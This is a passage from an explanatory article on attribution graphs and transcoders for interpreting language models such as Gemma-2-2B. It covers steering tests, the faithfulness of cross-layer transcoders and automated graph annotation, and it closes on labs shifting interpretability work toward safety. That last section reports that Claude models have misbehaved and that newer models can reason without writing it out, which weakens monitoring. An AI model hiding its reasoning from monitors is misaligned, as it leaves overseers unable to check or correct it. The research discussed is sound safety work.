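The top answer, "Sacramento", is more informative than "California" or "Los Angeles" would have been. A strong push towards California might make any Californian place more likely, and "San" is probably the start of San Francisco or San Diego. But Sacramento is the state's capital, so the part of the computation that selects a capital still seems to have worked.

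It isn't entirely clear what Hanna and colleagues tested. The prompt in their chart, "Fact: The state containing Dallas has its capital in", differs from the one in their text. They write that they used CLTs for this experiment, and the choice of layers suggests that they did. A PLT feature writes only to its own layer, so changes in layers 16 to 21 would have missed the three "Texas" nodes in layers 4, 7 and 14 of the linked graph. The linked graph therefore probably shows different Texas features from those that produced these probabilities.

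Lindsey and colleagues traced the prompt "The state containing Dallas has its capital in" and found shortcut paths directly from Dallas to Austin alongside the path through Texas. Gemma-2-2B therefore seems both to work out the answer in two steps and to rely on a memorised association. The shortcuts might explain why "Austin" kept a probability of 0.087 after the swap, although incomplete suppression of the Texas features could also explain it.

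### What a successful test proves

Some of the agreement between a graph and a steering experiment is almost guaranteed. Suppose a graph shows feature A exciting feature B, which excites feature C, which promotes a word. If a researcher suppresses A, B will almost certainly weaken, because the experiment uses the same fixed connection that the software used to calculate the edge between them. Ameisen and colleagues say that the effect on B comes "for free", at least when attention stays frozen. The real test is whether C also weakens and the word becomes less likely.

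The usual way of steering, constrained patching, limits how many of these knock-on effects can occur. Researchers calculate the MLP outputs for a range of layers once, with the chosen features changed, and hold them at those values, so only later layers can change in response. In the Sacramento experiment the range ended at layer 21. Only the MLPs in the last four layers could change, so the result can't confirm steps between features inside the range. The alternative, iterative patching, recalculates the features in every layer. It captures more knock-on effects, but errors build up because the transcoders encode and decode the activity repeatedly.

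Steering also often needs unnaturally strong changes. Ameisen and colleagues report that setting features to zero often isn't enough to change the output much, so they multiply them by negative numbers. In the acronym graph, multiplying a group of features that promotes the letter A by −1 had little effect on the answer, but multiplying it by −5 had a clear effect. They suspect that their interventions capture only part of each mechanism, even when the graph is right about a feature's role.

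These strong changes put the model in states it wouldn't reach by itself. Multiplying a Texas feature's activation of 4 by −4 gives −16, but transcoder feature activations are never negative in normal operation. If the answer changes with a multiplier of −4, that shows the feature can affect the output, but it is weaker evidence that the feature produced "Austin" at its ordinary strength.

Researchers also have some freedom to choose favourable settings. Ameisen and colleagues typically tried several layer ranges and reported the one with the largest effect. They changed whole supernodes and mainly checked whether the effects went in the expected direction. They describe this validation as "very coarse", because a graph makes much more detailed predictions about individual features.

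They also ran two broader checks on Anthropic's own models. One resembled their test of influence on the output, but after switching off each feature they measured the change in each later feature instead of the change in the answer. The rank correlation between these changes and the influence calculated from the graph was 0.72, where 1 would mean identical rankings. This is good agreement, but some of it presumably comes from the direct effects that are nearly guaranteed.

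In the other check, they made the same small changes to the 18-layer research model and to its local replacement model, the version that attribution graphs describe. One layer later, the resulting changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. The match worsened in later layers, more so for the sizes of the changes than for their directions. Predictions for a feature's near neighbours are therefore more trustworthy than those for the far end of a long chain. PLTs, which most of Neuronpedia's graphs use, gave broadly similar results, though errors built up slightly faster over several layers in the largest PLTs.

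For Gemma-2-2B, the most extensive evidence comes from *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting*, which used fixed rules to create supernodes and then tested them with 45,596 entity swaps, much like replacing Texas with California. The labelled supernodes steered the model as predicted in all four factual domains, so the Dallas result looks less like a lucky example, at least for factual recall. But the tests used CLTs, so they don't directly validate the PLT graphs that Neuronpedia generates for the same model.

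## What researchers have learned from shared graphs

Most of the early findings came from repeating Anthropic's work on Claude 3.5 Haiku with much smaller open models. In August 2025, Lindsey and colleagues collected these findings in *The Circuits Research Landscape*, a joint report by Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Goodfire, EleutherAI and Decode Research. They admit that small models often gave less "exciting" results than Haiku. Some of the graphs are on Neuronpedia, but the report also covers studies its contributors ran elsewhere with their own code.

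### Known results in smaller models

The Dallas graph replicates a result from Haiku. Like Haiku, Gemma-2-2B represents Texas as an intermediate step before answering Austin, though it also has paths to Austin that skip this step. Hanna and colleagues replicated a second Haiku result with the prompt "Hecho: Michael Jordan juega al" (Spanish for "Fact: Michael Jordan plays"). They found that Gemma-2-2B, like Haiku, has separate features for the idea of basketball and for the language of the answer.

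The shared annotation has six nodes for basketball, five for sports, five for "play" and 13 for "Spanish / non-English text". All 13 language nodes are above the last word, "al", in layers 17 to 25, near the end of the model.

To test the language group, Hanna and colleagues multiplied its activations by −2 at every position and had Gemma-2-2B continue the text. The model's original continuation was "baloncesto en la NBA". After the change, it wrote "basket for the Boston Celtics", switching from Spanish to English but staying on the topic of basketball, as expected from the graph.

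They show only one continuation of each kind, and the steered one is slightly wrong because Jordan never played for the Celtics. The test also doesn't show whether these features represent Spanish or any language other than English. Swapping in French features, like the swap of Texas for California, would have been a more specific test. Still, this experiment used the Gemma Scope PLTs, so it applies directly to the graphs Neuronpedia generates for this model.

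The clause-boundary result came from outside Neuronpedia. Michael Hanna and Aaron Mueller had studied how Llama-3.2-1B, a small model from Meta, handles fragments such as "Because the suspect changed the file". Here "the file" could be what the suspect changed or the subject of a new clause, as in "the file was discarded". Changing the relevant features changed how the model continued the sentence. Transcoder circuits then showed features for a token that ends a clause and for a token that is a sentence's subject.

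### Rhymes and "greater than"

Lindsey and colleagues also report the unexpected finding that models have features for the letters in a word, such as "begins with the letter A", especially where spelling or sound matters. To find a rhyme for "bent", models seem to combine a dedicated "-ent" feature with features for words that end in "-nt", "-en" and even "-es".

The model may combine several rough rules, or it may have one good rhyme feature that the transcoder split into pieces. Lindsey and colleagues don't know which, and the graph would look much the same either way.

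In Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, the company trained a CLT on GPT-2 Small and traced "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", which should continue with a number above 11. Earlier researchers had found neurons that promote years after the starting year and suppress years before it. Goodfire picked the features with the strongest effects on the ten likeliest answers, then ran about 100 versions of the prompt with different starting years:

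| Feature | Starting years that activate it | Numbers it promotes |
|---|---|---|
| 425104 | Most | Large ones, especially above 60 |
| 461858 | 6 to 14 | About 10 to 30 |
| 349410 | 11 only | Around 11 |
| 399423 | Odd years | Even numbers |
| 402486 | Below 27 | Small ones |

None of these features follows a strict "greater than" rule. Feature 425104 promotes 62 even when the war started in 1790. Feature 402486 favours small numbers, the opposite of what the task requires, yet it ranked 14th of 137 features by influence. The odd-to-even feature is also active on the "and" in "pros and cons", so Goodfire suggests that it may represent opposites in general. However, an odd starting year gives no reason to expect an even final one.

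Goodfire recovered relevant features without the laborious experiments of the original study, but its results were messier overall. One likely reason is that it selected features from a single prompt, so its list would include a feature that matters only for 1711 but miss one that matters only for 1764. Goodfire also found that some features behaved differently in ordinary text than in its year-by-year tests, and couldn't explain why.

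### Which transcoder gives a better graph

The August report also compared transcoder designs on GPT-2. Lindsey and colleagues trained each design on 100 million tokens, kept the number of parameters roughly equal, and calculated replacement scores on 260 prompts. CLTs generally scored higher than PLTs at the same sparsity, but not dramatically so. The CLTs were a quarter as wide (32,768 against 131,072) because each CLT feature needs extra parameters to write to later layers.

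Skip connections, which add a direct linear path from a transcoder's input to its output, reduced the transcoder's error but usually lowered the replacement score on GPT-2. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that the extra path also carries forward errors from earlier layers. On Llama-3.2-1B, skip connections gave some advantage overall, though less than CLTs did.

In another experiment, researchers trained the transcoders to bring the whole replacement model's predictions closer to the original model's. The gap between the two sets of predictions, measured by KL divergence, fell from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score also fell, from 0.723 to 0.705. A replacement model can get better at matching the original's predictions without producing graphs that explain more.

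The comparison led to a practical rule that transcoders should be trained with five to ten times as many active features per token as the finished graph should have, with pruning removing the rest. For a graph with about 10 features per token, that means training with 50 to 100.

### The case against cross-layer transcoders

A graph with a high replacement score may still show different steps from the ones the original model takes. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) argues that these transcoders tend to replace a chain of steps with shortcuts.

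The researchers tested this on a tiny model they built by hand, so they knew exactly how it worked. The model computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where XOR is true if exactly one of its two inputs is true. The first layer calculates intermediate results and the second combines them. A CLT reproduced the model's output on all 16 possible inputs but used no second-layer features. It had learned a lookup table from the inputs straight to the answer, whereas a PLT kept the second step.

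Cross-layer transcoder (CLT) training favors stretching one early feature across later layers over activating a new feature in each. The penalty on an active feature depends on the combined length of everything it writes, so one feature that writes equally strong signals to four layers adds √4 = 2 units, while four separate features would add 4.

Real models are harder to judge because nobody knows the right answer. In Gemma-2-2B, the researchers found that nearly all direct contributions to the top output came from the first two layers in CLT graphs but were spread fairly evenly across layers in PLT graphs. The two kinds of graph also differed for the MIT software licence, where the model predicts "sell" after "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or".

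The PLT graph had general features for lists of present-tense verbs, and suppressing them changed "sell" to "selling". Steering them had a similar effect on a made-up licence. The CLT graph had no such features, and in it the answer looked purely memorised. The steering results are good evidence that the verb features exist, but they don't rule out memorisation as the main cause of the answer.

PLTs aren't guaranteed to be faithful either. An article in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread gives examples where a transcoder computes absolute value differently from the model. Two neurons can compute this function exactly, but a transcoder could instead have a feature that activates only when the input is −3 and then writes 3. The output would be right, but the model has no such step.

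This dispute matters most for the Haiku graphs and Goodfire's study, which both used CLTs. It also means a direct path from Dallas to Austin in a CLT graph could be a shortcut that the transcoder learned rather than one the model uses. The usual Gemma-2-2B graphs on Neuronpedia use PLTs, which avoid this bias but probably give lower replacement scores.

### Reusing the annotations

So far, shared annotations have been most useful as a benchmark for automated methods. Hanna and colleagues published 15 annotated Gemma-2-2B graphs with their library. In *LLMs can annotate attribution graphs*, Ameen Patel, Max Zhang and Nathan Hu (2026) used these graphs to test whether a language model could group the nodes instead of a person.

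In this method, GPT-5 mini, an OpenAI model, first describes each feature using five text passages from Neuronpedia and the tokens that the feature promotes or suppresses. It then proposes supernodes for the 50 most influential features, assigns the remaining features in batches of 50, and merges or removes weak groups.

Patel and colleagues scored the groups with two tests, both judged by a language model. In feature detection, the judge reads a description of a supernode and picks its one member from ten feature descriptions. In text detection, it picks the five passages out of ten that activate the supernode's features.

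| Grouping | Features grouped | Feature detection | Text detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 33.7 | 66.6% | 81.8% |
| GPT-5 mini, top 50 features | 26.9 | 80.8% | 81.7% |
| GPT-5 mini, top 100 features | 48.5 | 83.1% | 82.1% |
| GPT-5 mini, all features | 207.5 | 93.4% | 83.2% |
| Random groups | – | 22.1% | 54.7% |

The feature detection test favours GPT-5 mini, which makes its large lead less impressive. GPT-5 mini formed its groups from written descriptions, and the test asks whether a judge can match written descriptions. People also group features by their role on a particular prompt, which would lower their score on this test. Ameisen and colleagues did this when they put a "synergy" feature in the "Michael Jordan" group. Text detection is fairer because it uses actual passages, and GPT-5 mini and people score about equally on it. Neither test checks whether the groups form a correct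 circuit.

In a second experiment, Patel and colleagues wrote 100 prompts like the Dallas prompt, 50 about US states and 50 about countries. The method found a supernode for the intermediate step in 97 of them. In two of the other three, the graph contained features for that step but the method failed to group them. In the last, the pruned graph had no feature for it.

They also found that setting these supernodes to zero made the correct answer less likely, and doubling them made it more likely. These changes are much smaller than multiplying by −4 or 10, so the results are better evidence that the model normally uses the intermediate step.

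The method cost about $0.05 for a heavily pruned graph of 40 to 80 features and $0.60 for one with about 585, far less than annotating by hand. But it failed on arithmetic, where its labels were too coarse to show the structure researchers already knew was there. A label such as "numbers" may be accurate for every feature in a group without showing how the model adds. The method ignores each feature's layer and position, as well as the graph's edges.

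Cheap annotation also lets researchers search for circuits without choosing a behaviour first. Patel and colleagues annotated graphs for 1,000 Wikipedia snippets, had another model pick the ten most promising, and found two interesting ones. In one, the text "Soon after leaving the city, the highway begins to follow the North" activated features for rivers, although it never mentions water. The model predicted "Fork" and, when allowed to continue, wrote "Fork of the Flathead River". They suggest that the model was planning ahead. Suppressing the river features would be a good way to test this.

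### Other ways to group features

Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, group features by behaviour instead of by description. Their rule-based method, used in the large entity-swap test on Gemma-2-2B, takes graphs from Neuronpedia's API and checks where each feature is active on four or five related prompts. One feature in the Dallas graph was active on "is", which is hard to interpret from a single prompt. On the other prompts it was also active on "the" and "as", always just before "capital", so the rules named it "Say (capital)".

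Researchers compared automatically generated groups of features with the human annotation of the Dallas graph by using each to try to change the model's answer from each of the other 49 states' capitals to Austin. The automatic groups succeeded for 40 states and the human groups for 38, although the human groups contain only 21 features, compared with 458 in the automatic ones. Random features with the same layer distribution never succeeded, and the most influential features, chosen without regard to meaning, succeeded for only six states. However, the human annotation covered only the Texas side of each swap, and the automatic method supplied the other state's features in both cases.

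Results varied a lot by subject. Across all pairs, Birardi and Paulo redirected the answer in 72.8% of swaps between state capitals and 77.8% between book authors, but only 41.7% between company founders and 18.9% between painters. These are best-case rates, because the researchers tried seven combinations of features for each pair and searched for a strength that worked. Random features redirected the answer far less often under the same search.

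*Circuit-Diff* (Friedman and Song, 2026) describes a third method, ADAG, by Arora, Wu, Steinhardt and Schwettmann. ADAG groups components that respond to similar input tokens and affect similar outputs, then has a language model label the groups. It therefore uses graph information that Patel and colleagues' method leaves out. Its developers demonstrated it on neurons, but it can also work with transcoder features.

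Some people analyze graphs without using labels. Michael J. Kenney, whose background is in the physical sciences, built circuit-motifs, a tool that loads any graph in Neuronpedia's format and looks for recurring patterns of connections, a technique biologists use on gene networks. Lin and colleagues featured the tool on Neuronpedia's blog in April 2026 as an example of borrowing from other fields, but didn't report any discoveries made with it.

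### From one prompt to a general explanation

An attribution graph, which Lindsey and colleagues call an "execution trace", can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but not directly how it adds any two numbers. To learn the general method, a researcher has to study many related prompts and work out what they share. The 97 capitals graphs are a modest start, because they show the same kind of intermediate step across many places.

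Attribution graphs may also miss the geometry a model uses to add. Other researchers have found evidence that models represent numbers along a helix, a shape that circles as it rises, and add them using trigonometry. Attribution graphs of addition instead show lookup features for different combinations of inputs. Lindsey and colleagues say that transcoders can "shatter" such shapes, because their training rewards preserving information but not its geometry. Merging more graphs wouldn't necessarily reveal the helix, because each may contain only fragments of it.

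In 2025, Hanna and colleagues called combining circuits into one mechanism an open question. Friedman and Song have since released a tool that pools a feature's score over several wordings of the same fact, but they didn't evaluate it.

In the main experiment, the researchers edit one fact in Gemma-2-2B, for example moving the Eiffel Tower from Paris to Rome, and compare graphs of the same prompt before and after the edit to find features that appear or disappear. Across 24 edits, they activated the top 5% of the features that appeared in the unedited model. This raised the score of the new answer by 9.98, compared with 5.90 for an equal number of features chosen by influence alone. Choosing features by influence worked as well or better for suppressing the old answer.

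Friedman and Song also found that the CLT became least reliable where they had edited the model. They kept the same CLT after the edit, and its replacement score fell by a median of about 0.3 on prompts about the edited fact but barely changed on prompts about other facts. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use graphs to study the effects of further training.

### Changing priorities at the large labs

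Two of the labs behind the August report have since moved away from the goal that attribution graphs were meant to serve. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced on 1 December 2025 that Google DeepMind's team had shifted from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems that bear more directly on AI safety.

In May, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) included a preliminary finding that a feature's downstream connections predict whether steering it will change the model's behaviour. Anthropic's interpretability team had long aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into components and describing how these interact. But on 3 December, Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now favours work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

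Lindsey's practical reasons are that Claude models have misbehaved in ways that need investigating, and that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading their output may catch less. Lindsey adds that completely explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating internal activity into text is already useful for monitoring.

None of this invalidates the circuits researchers have found, and a graph could still help investigate a particular incident. But with Anthropic focused on other work, solving problems such as merging graphs and recovering geometry may depend more on the outside researchers who use the public tools.
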